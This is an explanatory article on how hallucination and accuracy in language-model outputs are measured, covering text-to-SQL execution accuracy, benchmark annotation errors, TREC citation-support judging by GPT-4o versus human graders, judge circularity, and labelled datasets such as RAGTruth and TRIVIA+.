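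Annotators in this task can mark any stretch of text, so Kasner and colleagues measured how far the marked stretches overlapped. Cohen's kappa doesn't suit the task because it needs a fixed list of items to label. Their main score, F1, combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The best model, o3-mini, scored 0.33 against the crowdworkers when the category also had to match, and 0.46 when it didn't. The crowdworkers agreed with one another no better, and even the researchers averaged only 0.44 among themselves on a set of 12 texts.

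The team then reviewed samples of the marks without knowing whether crowdworkers or models had made them. They judged 45% of the crowdworkers' marks fully correct, compared with 49.5% of the models' marks. The models' figure also includes a second task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. The sample of the models' marks had equal numbers from each category, regardless of how common it was, so 49.5% is not the share of all their marks that were correct. Common mistakes by the models included flagging harmless rounding as misleading and wrongly reporting that wind data was missing.

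The models' correct marks overlapped with the crowdworkers' by only 24%, or 51% if categories are ignored. A model could therefore lose points for finding a real error that the crowdworker had missed, so agreement with a single crowdworker is a weak test of a judge. It is also a weak reason to prefer crowdworkers, who cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, compared with $3.60 for o3-mini.

*Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that GPT-4o marked about 1.5 to 2 times as many errors as a group of human annotators, often for nonsensical reasons. No model agreed with the annotators as well as a second human group did. A hallucination rate based on GPT-4o's marks would have been much too high.

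Researchers have continued to use language models this way. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) instructs a model to mark any fact that the data contradicts or can't confirm, as well as misleading statements and other problems. By this definition, a lucky guess about the next opponent would be an error, though Thomson and Reiter's annotators would have accepted it.

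### Scoring a database query by its result

Companies keep much of their data in databases that people query in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system uses a language model to turn a question into an SQL query, which is then run on the database. The figure in the answer always comes from the database, not the model, but as with RIG, it can answer a different question from the one asked.

The simplest test is whether the model's query is identical to a reference query written by a person. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, points out that this *exact match* test fails queries that differ only in the order of their conditions. The usual measure is therefore *execution accuracy*, in which the tester runs both queries on the same database and passes the model's query if the results match.

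But a wrong query can also produce a matching result. Consider an invented library with this record of loans:

| Member | Month |
|---|---|
| Ana | March |
| Ben | March |
| Chloe | March |
| Ana | April |

The question is how many members borrowed something in March. The reference query counts each member once:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT member) FROM loans WHERE month = 'March';
```

The model's query leaves out one word:

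```sql
SELECT COUNT(member) FROM loans WHERE month = 'March';
```

Both queries return 3, so the model's query passes. But it counts loans rather than members. If Ana had borrowed a second book in March, the model's query would have returned 4, while the right answer would still have been 3.

Developers often train text-to-SQL models by rewarding queries whose results match the reference, but results can match even when the query is wrong. Zhu and Choi (2026) report an average false-pass rate of 32.8% for this kind of reward in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*.

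Execution accuracy can also mark a good query as wrong. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a result with the right columns in a different order. The method also needs a reference query for every question. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that no such query exists for the questions a company's users ask from day to day, so the method works for benchmarks but not for monitoring a system in use.

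### Errors in the reference queries

The reference queries are often wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two popular benchmarks and found errors in 263 of 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples that have public reference queries (62.8%).

Many errors came from misunderstanding the data or the subject. One reference query for a weather question swapped latitude and longitude. Another treated "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, although it includes kindergarten. In questions about Formula 1, annotators overlooked drivers who had finished one or more laps behind the leader.

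The 52.8% is not the share of reference queries that return a wrong answer. Jin and Zhu also counted ambiguous questions and errors in the background notes that accompany some questions. Other audits of BIRD arrived at much lower figures:

- Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, cite an earlier study that found errors in 6.91% of the reference queries in the development set, the larger collection from which Mini-Dev comes.
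- *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes corrections to 412 examples in the development set, or 27% of its 1,534.
- An earlier audit of Mini-Dev by a team called Arcwise found errors in 32.3% of the examples.

The audits differ in what they covered and what they counted as an error, and the auditors may also have missed errors. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent that ran its own queries to look for problems. Experts then reviewed everything it flagged and rejected 17% of its flags for Mini-Dev. The agent probably helped the experts find subtle errors, but reading its explanation first may also have made them more inclined to see an error. Two authors checked each flagged example separately, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

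To see how much the errors mattered, Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 examples from the development set and retested 16 text-to-SQL systems. They changed 48 examples, including the reference query in 41 of them. In six cases they also changed the data in the database, because a wrong query would otherwise have returned the right result, as in the library example.

| System | Rank before | Rank after |
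|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

The rankings before and after correction had a rank correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order. Before correction, the sample's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the small sample isn't the main reason the order changed. Still, correcting a different hundred examples would have given a somewhat different ranking.

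After the benchmark was corrected, CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. It went from wrong to right on 26 questions and from right to wrong on seven. For 12 of the 26, Jin and Zhu had changed only the reference query. CHESS's original queries for 11 of these already matched the corrected reference, so the benchmark had wrongly marked them as errors. For the other 14, Jin and Zhu had also rewritten the question or the background note, so CHESS may have done better partly because its instructions were clearer.

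Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, dropped from 56% to 52%. In two cases it lost credit for leaving out the word DISTINCT. The human annotators had made the same mistake, so the original benchmark had counted those answers as correct.

Pei and colleagues instead had a language model judge the query. If the tested model's result differs from the reference result, the judge first decides whether the query answers the question, without seeing the reference. It then looks at the reference query for evidence that the tested model's query is wrong, but it can also conclude that the reference is wrong or that the question is ambiguous. If the results match, the judge goes straight to comparing the two queries, to catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

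Researchers tested the ROSE method on 585 queries that two experts had labelled. Execution accuracy agreed with the experts at a kappa of only 0.26. ROSE reached 0.80 with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, 0.70 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1. These values probably overstate ROSE's agreement with experts, because the researchers kept only queries on which both experts agreed, which removed the hardest cases.

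The choice of measure strongly affects both failure rates and rankings. On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 failed 44% of the questions by execution accuracy but only 11% by ROSE, and moved from eighth to first among 19 methods. CSC-SQL-32B improved by only seven percentage points and fell from first to sixth. Pei and colleagues explain that models trained on a benchmark's examples learn its conventions, so their queries match the references more often. The judge and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, which could have helped GPT-5, but DeepSeek's general-purpose model also gained 20 points, so favouritism can't fully explain the gains.

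The two remedies rank systems differently. CHESS tied for first on Jin and Zhu's corrected examples but came eleventh of 19 by ROSE. OpenSearch-SQL came eleventh of 16 on the corrected examples but fourth by ROSE. The teams used different questions, and perhaps different versions of the systems. Both results are good evidence against the original ranking, but they don't yet establish a new one.

Corrections to the training data also helped. Zhu and Choi had experts check 2,500 of BIRD's training examples, and the experts found errors in 61%. A version of the model Kimi-K2.6 was trained on the corrected examples, with a reward that also checked whether the queries were equivalent. It scored 93.0% on a corrected version of Mini-Dev when it chose among 16 attempts. That is close to the published human score of 92.96%, but people answered different questions, from BIRD's separate test set.

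## Cited answers judged by people and by a language model at TREC

Many grounded systems cite a passage after each sentence, so a labeller can check one sentence against one short text. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an annual series of tests in which research teams run their systems on the same questions. In 2024, NIST's trained graders and the language model GPT-4o both labelled about 11,000 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage.

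In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report results for 45 submissions on 36 questions. GPT-4o judged a sentence to have no support about half as often as the human graders did, but it ranked the submissions in much the same order. The team suggests that language models can be a reliable alternative to people for judging support.

### How TREC scored citations

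The organisers took the topics from recent Bing searches that called for long answers, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Systems answered from a collection of 113.5 million web passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and could cite up to 20 of them per sentence. The labeller read a sentence and a cited passage and chose one of three labels:

- *Full support* (1 point): the passage supports everything in the sentence.
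- *Partial support* (0.5 points): the passage supports some of it.
- *No support* (0 points): the passage supports none of it.

The instructions given to GPT-4o suggested putting "according to the citation" in front of the sentence, which is essentially the test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021.

*Weighted precision* is the average number of points over the citations checked. *Weighted recall* is the average over all sentences, with 0 points for a sentence that has no citation. In the article's example, an answer has three sentences. One passage partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation:

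$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.5+1}{2}=0.75\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{0.5+1}{3}=0.5$$

A system can rank very differently on the two scores. On the 22 topics that graders labelled without help, one GPT-4o-based submission ranked fifth for precision (0.698) but about 23rd for recall (0.445), because roughly a third of its sentences had no citation.

Like Vals AI's accuracy score for legal tools, both scores give partial credit, so neither converts directly into a hallucination rate.

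To save money, the organisers had only the first citation of each sentence checked. One sentence in the Taylor Swift answer cites three passages for its account of her relationship with John Mayer. The grader and GPT-4o both labelled it as partially supported by the first passage, but nobody checked whether the other two supported the rest. A system can also cite the wrong passage for a statement that another retrieved passage supports. The scores therefore probably overstate how much of the answers the retrieved passages did not support.

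### Two sets of labels

Graders labelled 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The table shows how often each combination of labels occurred. Some cells come from the article, and the others were calculated from its totals.

| Graders' label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
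| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

The labels matched for 56% of pairs. Chance alone would produce 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. When the labels differed, GPT-4o was usually more lenient, giving the higher label for 31% of all pairs and the lower one for 13%.

The gap between the graders' hallucination rate and GPT-4o's depends on whether partial support counts as hallucination. If only "no support" counts, the graders' rate is 34.7% and GPT-4o's is 18.0%. If partial support counts too, the rates are 59% and 54%. These two rates are close because most disagreements cancelled out in the total; the graders and GPT-4o still disagreed on 26% of pairs about whether support was full.

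GPT-4o can also be stricter than human labellers, as in *Real-World Summarization*, where it marked far more errors than people did. Because the same model can understate the hallucination rate in one task and overstate it in another, a correction worked out on one task can't safely be applied to another.

### Graders who see the model's label

For the other 14 topics, graders saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Their labels matched GPT-4o's for 72% of 4,165 pairs. *Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, is an obvious explanation, but these topics could also have been easier to agree on.

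The published figures allow a partial check. They show how often graders chose the same label as GPT-4o:

| GPT-4o's label | Graders agreed, label hidden | Graders agreed, label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66% | 76% |
| Partial | 33% | 59% |
| None | 76% | 84% |

GPT-4o used "partial", the most disputed label, slightly less often on the second set of topics, but the change in the mix of labels explains hardly any of the increase in agreement. If graders had accepted each label as often as they did on the first set, overall agreement would have been only 57%. Agreement rose most for partial support, where the right answer is least clear and a suggestion is likely to have the most influence.

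Higher agreement doesn't show whether the graders' labels got better or worse. Seeing the model's label may prompt a grader to look again for a supporting line they had missed, or a tired grader may simply accept it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this acceptance the "rubber-stamp effect" and cite experiments in which people accepted a model's label even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest including some deliberately wrong labels to see whether graders object.

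The TREC graders did not simply copy GPT-4o's labels, since they found no support for 31% of these pairs and GPT-4o found none for 19%. But without planted errors, or a second group labelling the same pairs unaided, the 72% is weak evidence of GPT-4o's accuracy, because GPT-4o influenced the labels it was compared with.

### Why the rankings still agree

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings by taking the share of system pairs in the same order and subtracting the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Thakur and colleagues report values above 0.79 for both scores, with and without visible labels. The 45 submissions form 990 pairs, so at a tau of 0.79 about 104 pairs are in the opposite order.

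A judge can rank systems in the same order as human graders even when its rates are badly wrong. Suppose three systems each have 100 citations, and graders find no support for 10, 30 and 50 of them. If the judge finds no support for 5, 15 and 25, its rates are half the graders' rates, but tau is 1 because the order is the same.

Two features of the TREC data had a similar effect. Each submission had about 150 labels in the unaided condition, so many of the disagreements averaged out. The submissions also differed widely in quality. The best one had a weighted precision of 0.793 from graders and 0.868 from GPT-4o, while a weaker one had 0.368 and 0.494. Adding about 0.1 to most scores rarely changes the ranking when the gaps are that large.

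*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* warns against inferring good labels from good rankings. It cites a study of conversational systems in which the ranking correlation was 1, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric. A developer choosing between two very different systems may need only the ranking. A hospital or law firm may instead need to know how often an answer will be unsupported. A high tau doesn't validate that rate, but a sample of graders' labels can be used to correct it statistically.

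The ranking is also less dependable for close competitors. Two pairs of submissions appear, from their names, to differ only in the model that wrote the answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Precision, graders | Precision, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.654 | 0.741 |
| Command R+ | 0.642 | 0.778 |
| GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.605 | 0.711 |

The judge reversed the order both times. GPT-4o ranked its own answers second, although researchers often worry that a judge will favour text from its own model. Differences this small could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence about favouritism in either direction.

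### A third opinion on the disputed pairs

To investigate the disagreements between the first grader and GPT-4o, Thakur and colleagues had another person label 537 of the disputed pairs from scratch. They drew about 15 per topic at random.

| First grader | Third person matched GPT-4o | Third person matched first grader | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with first grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen GPT-4o's label | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
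| Had seen GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The kappas of 0.27 and 0.07 highlighted in the article's introduction don't measure agreement across the whole collection, because the sample left out every pair on which the first grader and GPT-4o agreed. Low values are normal in such a sample. If there were only two possible labels, two equally reliable labellers would each match a third person on about half of the disputed items, so both kappas would be near zero even if the labellers were excellent.

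The sampling doesn't make the comparison between GPT-4o and the grader unfair, however. When the two gave the same label, a third person must agree with both or with neither, so those pairs don't favor either one. Since 44% of all pairs were disputed, the 20-point lead on disputed pairs in the first row becomes a lead of about nine points over all pairs.

Leniency is a more serious complication, because it may account for some of the third person's agreement with GPT-4o. The third person labelled half of the disputed pairs as fully supported, and GPT-4o had given the higher label in 70% of the disputes from the unaided condition. Someone who labelled all of those disputed pairs "partial" without reading them would have matched GPT-4o on about 55% and the grader on about 29%, close to the actual 51% and 31%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is still higher for GPT-4o, so leniency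 can't explain the whole result. But the result depends on one person, whose background the article doesn't describe, and a stricter person might have sided with the graders more often.

Some of the human graders' mistakes are obvious. One grader chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. Thakur and colleagues found that graders sometimes overlooked text in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes chose "full support" when the passage had nothing on the subject, perhaps because they relied on memory. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that only had a similar theme.

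The team also had Llama 3.1 405B label the disputed pairs. Its labels agreed strongly with GPT-4o's, with a kappa of 0.60 on the pairs that graders had labelled unaided. This agreement is weaker support for GPT-4o's labels than it seems, because both models had the same instructions and both labelled about half of the pairs "partial", so they may share a tendency to choose the middle label.

The re-labelling shows that some of GPT-4o's apparent mistakes were the graders' own, so the graders' labels can't be assumed correct. It doesn't establish that GPT-4o is reliable, because the third person rejected its label on about half of the disputed pairs, and in the unaided condition rejected both labels on 18% of them. It also doesn't settle whether the rate of unsupported sentences was closer to 35% or 18%. Several people would have to re-label a random sample of all the pairs to settle that,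 including pairs on which the grader and GPT-4o agreed.

### Results from 2025

The following year, the organisers used longer questions and replaced GPT-4o as the judge with GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. Labellers again checked only the first citation. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) publish scores for 17 questions and call the judge a reliable substitute for human graders for comparing submissions.

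The published recall scores give a tau of about 0.84 for the 55 submissions that both graders and the judge scored. The judge was again more generous, typically by 0.1 to 0.2, but not equally generous to everyone:

| Submission | Recall, graders | Recall, judge | Rank, graders | Rank, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.48 | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
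| rag25_qwen3_20_ag | 0.46 | 0.51 | 22 | 35 |
| hltcoe-gpt5.searcher | 0.41 | 0.68 | 28 | 16 |

With a tau of 0.84, a team can still move up or down by more than ten places. Upadhyay and colleagues don't report how often the judge and the graders chose the same support label. They do report this for another task, labelling the relevance of passages on a five-point scale, where the best automatic labeller matched the graders on only 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. However, a group of similar models ranked the search systems much as the graders did.

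A well-supported answer isn't necessarily useful. The submission with the best-supported sentences came last of 20 when graders checked how much of each question the answers covered. It covered 16% of the subtopics, while the submission that came first covered 70% but had a support score of only 0.36. A system can get a high support score by copying its sources. Dietz and Yang, in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, describe one that built reports from sentences taken word for word from the sources and scored 0.965 for support from an automatic judge. It also had the best coverage in its competition, so a system that copies can still cover a question well.

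Another TREC test that year, RAGTIME, was stricter and required every document cited for a sentence to support it fully. Graders were meant to label 25,032 pairs, but a mistake in sending out the work left almost a third of them (7,961) unlabelled, and the organisers used GPT-5 Mini to label the rest. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814 on 1,000 pairs that graders had labelled. The organisers found about the same level of agreement when they checked a small sample of the graders' work themselves. A published score described as human can therefore include a sizeable share of model labels.

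### The case against replacing graders

Most of this argument has been about relevance labels, which record whether a passage helps to answer a question. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) discussed ways of dividing the labelling between people and models. They found that an early model ranked search systems much as people did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.86, but still advised against giving up human graders.

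At TREC 2024, human graders and UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model for relevance labels, both assessed the submitted search results. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, 2024) concludes that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for scoring submissions. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagree in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, pointing out that tau between the two rankings of systems was 0.89 over all 75 systems but only 0.51 among the top 20, where researchers look for progress. Some systems were so weak that any labeller would have put them at the bottom, which raised the overall figure.

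Clarke and Dietz's main objection is *circularity*, meaning that developers can build the judge, or something like it, into the system it is meant to assess. Clarke's team had submitted a system that ordered its results using a language model's relevance labels. It ranked fifth when UMBRELA judged it and 28th when the human graders did.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using UMBRELA to reorder its results. Scores based on the graders' labels improved, but tau among the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with the graders' labels.

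The same can happen with citations. Suppose a system writes 100 sentences, 20 of them unsupported, and the judge detects 12 of the 20. If the developer deletes those 12, 8 of the remaining 88 sentences are unsupported. The true rate falls from 20% to 9%, but the rate measured by the judge falls to zero because it can't detect the 8 that remain.

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of this at TREC 2025. Systems that filtered their own citations with the judge's method got nearly perfect support scores from the judge, whatever their other differences. In a separate TREC test labelled by NIST graders, variants of the approach scored well below perfect and differed clearly from one another. The two tests used different questions and documents, so the comparison isn't exact. The researchers still recommend such filtering because it probably makes citations more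 faithful, but a judge can't then measure the result independently.

In defense of automatic labels, *UMBRELA* (2024) argues that a model may outperform graders who know little about the subject or misunderstand what the searcher wanted. Graders do make mistakes, as the Taylor Swift labels show. Automatic labels could also save money, since a large TREC evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The large-scale study found that giving graders help from a model brought the rankings no closer to those from fully manual labels, so combining the two may not be worth the cost.

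The low tau among the top 20 is also less serious than it looks. Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the differences could be noise, since good systems tend to have similar scores and graders had labelled results for only 27 questions. A second group of graders might also have ordered the top 20 differently, but nobody has measured that.

Circularity is harder to address, because a judge's good agreement with people on past systems doesn't show how well it will grade systems tuned to it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends keeping the judge's model and instructions secret, combining several judges and continuing to collect human labels. Secrecy helps only partly, because developers can often guess roughly how a judge works. Dietz and Yang build automatic judges themselves but say that a reliable evaluation has to involve human graders.

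### Auto-Judge

Both sides need evidence on how well judges work on new systems. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared collection and software for testing judges. The pilot version contains about 16,000 answers from three TREC 2025 tests. Researchers submit a judge, which scores the answers, and the organisers compare its output with the official results. They can measure agreement on the ranking, on individual labels and on which of two answers is better. They also delay the release of the official results, which makes it less likely that a judge's model was trained on them.

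In the first results, whether language model judges did better than a simple formula depended on the task. On DRAGUN, a test where systems write reports to help readers assess a news article, a formula based on matching words and answer length reached a tau of 0.53, while two language model judges reached 0.40 and 0.43. On the main retrieval-augmented generation test, the formula reached 0.26 and the language models reached 0.49 and 0.51.

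In the pilot's comparison for citation support, the official scores came from another automatic judge, so the result doesn't yet show how well a judge agrees with people. The two judges had the same instructions and ran on Llama 3.1 and 3.3, yet the tau between their rankings was only about 0.46. Farzi and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of version and to a different way of combining the labels. A support score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact model and scoring rule used to produce it.

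The organisers released data from TREC 2026 in August. According to the project's website, TREC Auto-Judge, the extended deadline for submitting judges is 14 October, and the comparison with graders' labels is scheduled for after the TREC 2026 conference.

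## Collections of answers labelled by people

The graders at TREC labelled answers to score one year's submissions. Other teams publish collections of labelled answers for general use. Each item has a source, an answer written by a language model, the graders' labels and usually a question. Developers train hallucination detectors on one part of a collection to flag what the graders flagged. They then test detectors on the rest by comparing the flags with the graders' labels.

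A detector trained this way learns the graders' decisions, good or bad. If the rules count every fact missing from the source as a hallucination, even a true one, the detector will learn to flag true additions. In a test on the same collection, a detector will lose points for accepting true additions or for finding errors the graders overlooked.

### RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used collections. Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) each responded to 2,965 prompts, giving 17,790 answers.

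| Task | Source | Answers | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everyday questions | three web passages | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Describing a restaurant or bar | Yelp data and reviews | 6,198 | 68.6% |
| Summarising news | one article | 5,658 | 29.8% |

The overall rate of 43.1% depends on this mix of tasks and on which models were tested. GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 66%.

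The graders had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They marked the exact words that were hallucinated, called a *span*, and put each span into one of four categories:

- *Evident conflict* is a plain contradiction, such as a wrong number. One source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but says that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. An answer gave 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures".
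- *Subtle conflict* is a change of wording that alters the meaning or severity of what the source says.
- *Evident baseless information* is an invented detail.
- *Subtle baseless information* goes beyond the source with inferred details, opinions or common assumptions.

Niu and colleagues also made rules for contentious cases. If an answer says a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention payment, the graders mark a hallucination, even though the statement may be true. They also mark one if the Wi-Fi field is empty and the answer says there is no Wi-Fi, because an empty field doesn't mean "no". Both kinds of span have an extra tag, so developers who disagree with these rules can leave them out.

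Two graders labelled each answer independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans. Spans are harder to agree on because graders who both think an answer is hallucinated can still mark different words. With 43.1% of answers hallucinated, 91.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, which is high for this kind of work.

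### Errors that RAGTruth's graders missed

The graders agreed closely but still overlooked a lot. When the company Blue Guardrails had two people independently relabel 408 of RAGTruth's test answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and its own broader relabelling of 2,675 test answers. A language model first checked every answer. In the 1,546 cases where it disagreed with the original labels, two of the paper's authors reviewed the answer separately and then discussed any differences.

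The new labels mark 1.68 times as many answers as hallucinated as the old ones. The authors marked at least one span in 676 answers where the original graders had marked none. If every answer the original graders flagged stayed flagged, the share of answers labelled as hallucinated rose from about 37% to about 62%.

The new labels also change what the old test results mean. Niu and colleagues had found that GPT-4 Turbo, when prompted to detect hallucinations, caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers, but only 46.9% of its flags were right. For a small Llama model trained on RAGTruth, 76.9% were right. They concluded that current language models couldn't identify hallucinations reliably. By the estimate above, about 1,100 of GPT-4 Turbo's flags were wrong under the original labels. If those included all 676 answers that Yu and colleagues later marked as hallucinated, about 79% of its flags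 were right. The actual figure is probably between 47% and 79%, so some of the trained model's advantage may have come from learning to miss the same hallucinations as the graders.

Relabelling doesn't produce a single agreed standard, however. Yu and colleagues ran their own detector with two different language models and tested it on both sets of new labels:

| Model running the detector | F1, Blue Guardrails' labels | F1, Yu and colleagues' labels |
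|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.776 | 0.845 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.887 | 0.795 |

GLM-4.7 is clearly better on one set and clearly worse on the other. It caught at least 98% of the hallucinated answers in both, but 19% of its flags were false by Blue Guardrails' labels and 34% by those of Yu and colleagues. Blue Guardrails left out the restaurant descriptions, which may explain part of the reversal. The labelling also differed, since Blue Guardrails' graders reviewed every answer, while Yu and colleagues kept the old label if the language model agreed with it. They checked 70 of those labels and found over 98% correct.

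Current judges disagree with the original labels even more. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which reports on a system for removing hallucinated claims, includes 176 answers that RAGTruth's graders had marked as free of hallucination. Three language models judged these answers before any repair. Qwen labelled 74% of them hallucinated, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. The paper acknowledges that its data can't show whether the system's edits to these answers removed errors that the graders had missed or damaged sound text. Either Qwen and Gemma apply different standards, or at least one of them is wrong about many of these answers.

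Developers still use RAGTruth. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) tests detectors on it and calls the graders' work "meticulous".

### TRIVIA+ and the choice of answers

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 existing collections, including FaithBench, which the next section covers. None met all seven of the paper's criteria, which include human labels, long sources and hallucinations that arose naturally. Whether the hallucinations arose naturally makes a large difference to detectors' scores. In HaluEval, an older collection, researchers produced the hallucinated answers by telling a model to write wrong ones. A detector trained on HaluEval reached an F1 of 0.996 there, but the same method reached only 0.671 on RAGTruth's question-answering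 task.

Their own collection, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers, of which graders found 1,123 unfaithful (35%). The sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. The team built the collection in four steps:

1. They took questions, sources and reference answers from five existing datasets and had a large commercial model answer the questions.
2. They compared each answer with the reference using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and kept the questions where the score was below 0.1.
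3. They put the same questions to two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.
4. Graders labelled each sentence *Supported*, *Contradicted*, *Not Mentioned* or *Supplementary* (a remark that makes no claim relevant to the question). One contradicted or unmentioned sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful.

The second step saves money, because labelling long documents is slow and most answers are sound. An answer that shares few words with the reference is more likely to be wrong, though it may just be worded differently. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and low overlap occurs in 60 of the hallucinated answers and 110 of the sound ones. Keeping only the 170 low-overlap answers raises the hallucinated share from 10% to 35% through selection alone.

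The 35% therefore reflects how the answers were selected and is not the rate a user of these models would experience. Even among the selected answers, 37% of those with overlap below 0.01 were hallucinated, compared with 20% of the rest. The overall share also depends on the choice of datasets. DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage, supplied 1,339 of the answers, and half of those were hallucinated. Without DROP, the overall share would be 24%. The commercial model hallucinated in 18% of its answers and the smaller models in over 40%.

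Selection also affects detectors' scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a judge, flagged 82% of the hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+, and 60% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. These figures imply that it also flagged about 29% of the sound answers. If it made errors at the same rates on a system that hallucinates in 5% of its answers, only about 13% of the answers it flagged would be hallucinated.

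The same arithmetic casts doubt on one of the article's findings. Chen and colleagues report that every detector did worse on long sources, and the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on the shortest to 0.62 on the longest. But hallucinations were also rarer in answers based on long sources (28% compared with 40%), and F1 falls when hallucinations are rarer, even if the detector is just as good. If the test answers followed the same pattern, that alone would lower the judge's F1 by about 0.09, its whole decline. The F1 of a detector trained on the collection fell by 0.22, so long sources probably did make it worse at detecting hallucinations.

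Labelling was difficult even after two rounds of training. Individual graders were right about 77% of the time, and when two graders agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The team therefore collected up to six labels per sentence, removed the weakest graders partway through and took the majority vote. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46 for items with three independent labels.

The kappa for TRIVIA+ is far below the 0.83 implied for RAGTruth, but this doesn't show that TRIVIA+ has worse labels. RAGTruth's graders often agreed that an answer was sound when both had missed an error. The final labels in TRIVIA+ are also majority votes, which should be more reliable than the individual labels used to calculate the kappa.

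### Experiments with wrong labels

Since many teams can't afford six labels per sentence, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when labels are worse. They made four alternative sets of labels for the same answers. One came from a language model, which matched the graders' final labels 74.9% of the time. For the other three, they changed about 15% of the final labels in different ways:

- They substituted the labels of one or more graders wherever those graders had disagreed with the majority.
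- They substituted minority labels from different graders at random.
- They flipped labels at random, whether or not any grader had disagreed.

The table shows the F1 of two detectors when the same output is scored against different test labels. The first detector is the judge with three labelled examples added to its instructions, and the second is a Mistral model trained on the collection.

| Test labels | Judge with examples | Trained model |
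|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Language model's labels | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Selected graders' minority labels | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Random minority labels | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 |

A team that relied on the language model's labels would think its judge was excellent. But the judge's instructions were an extended version of those used to produce the labels, so the high score mostly shows that two similar judges agree. Clarke and Dietz warned about this circularity at TREC.

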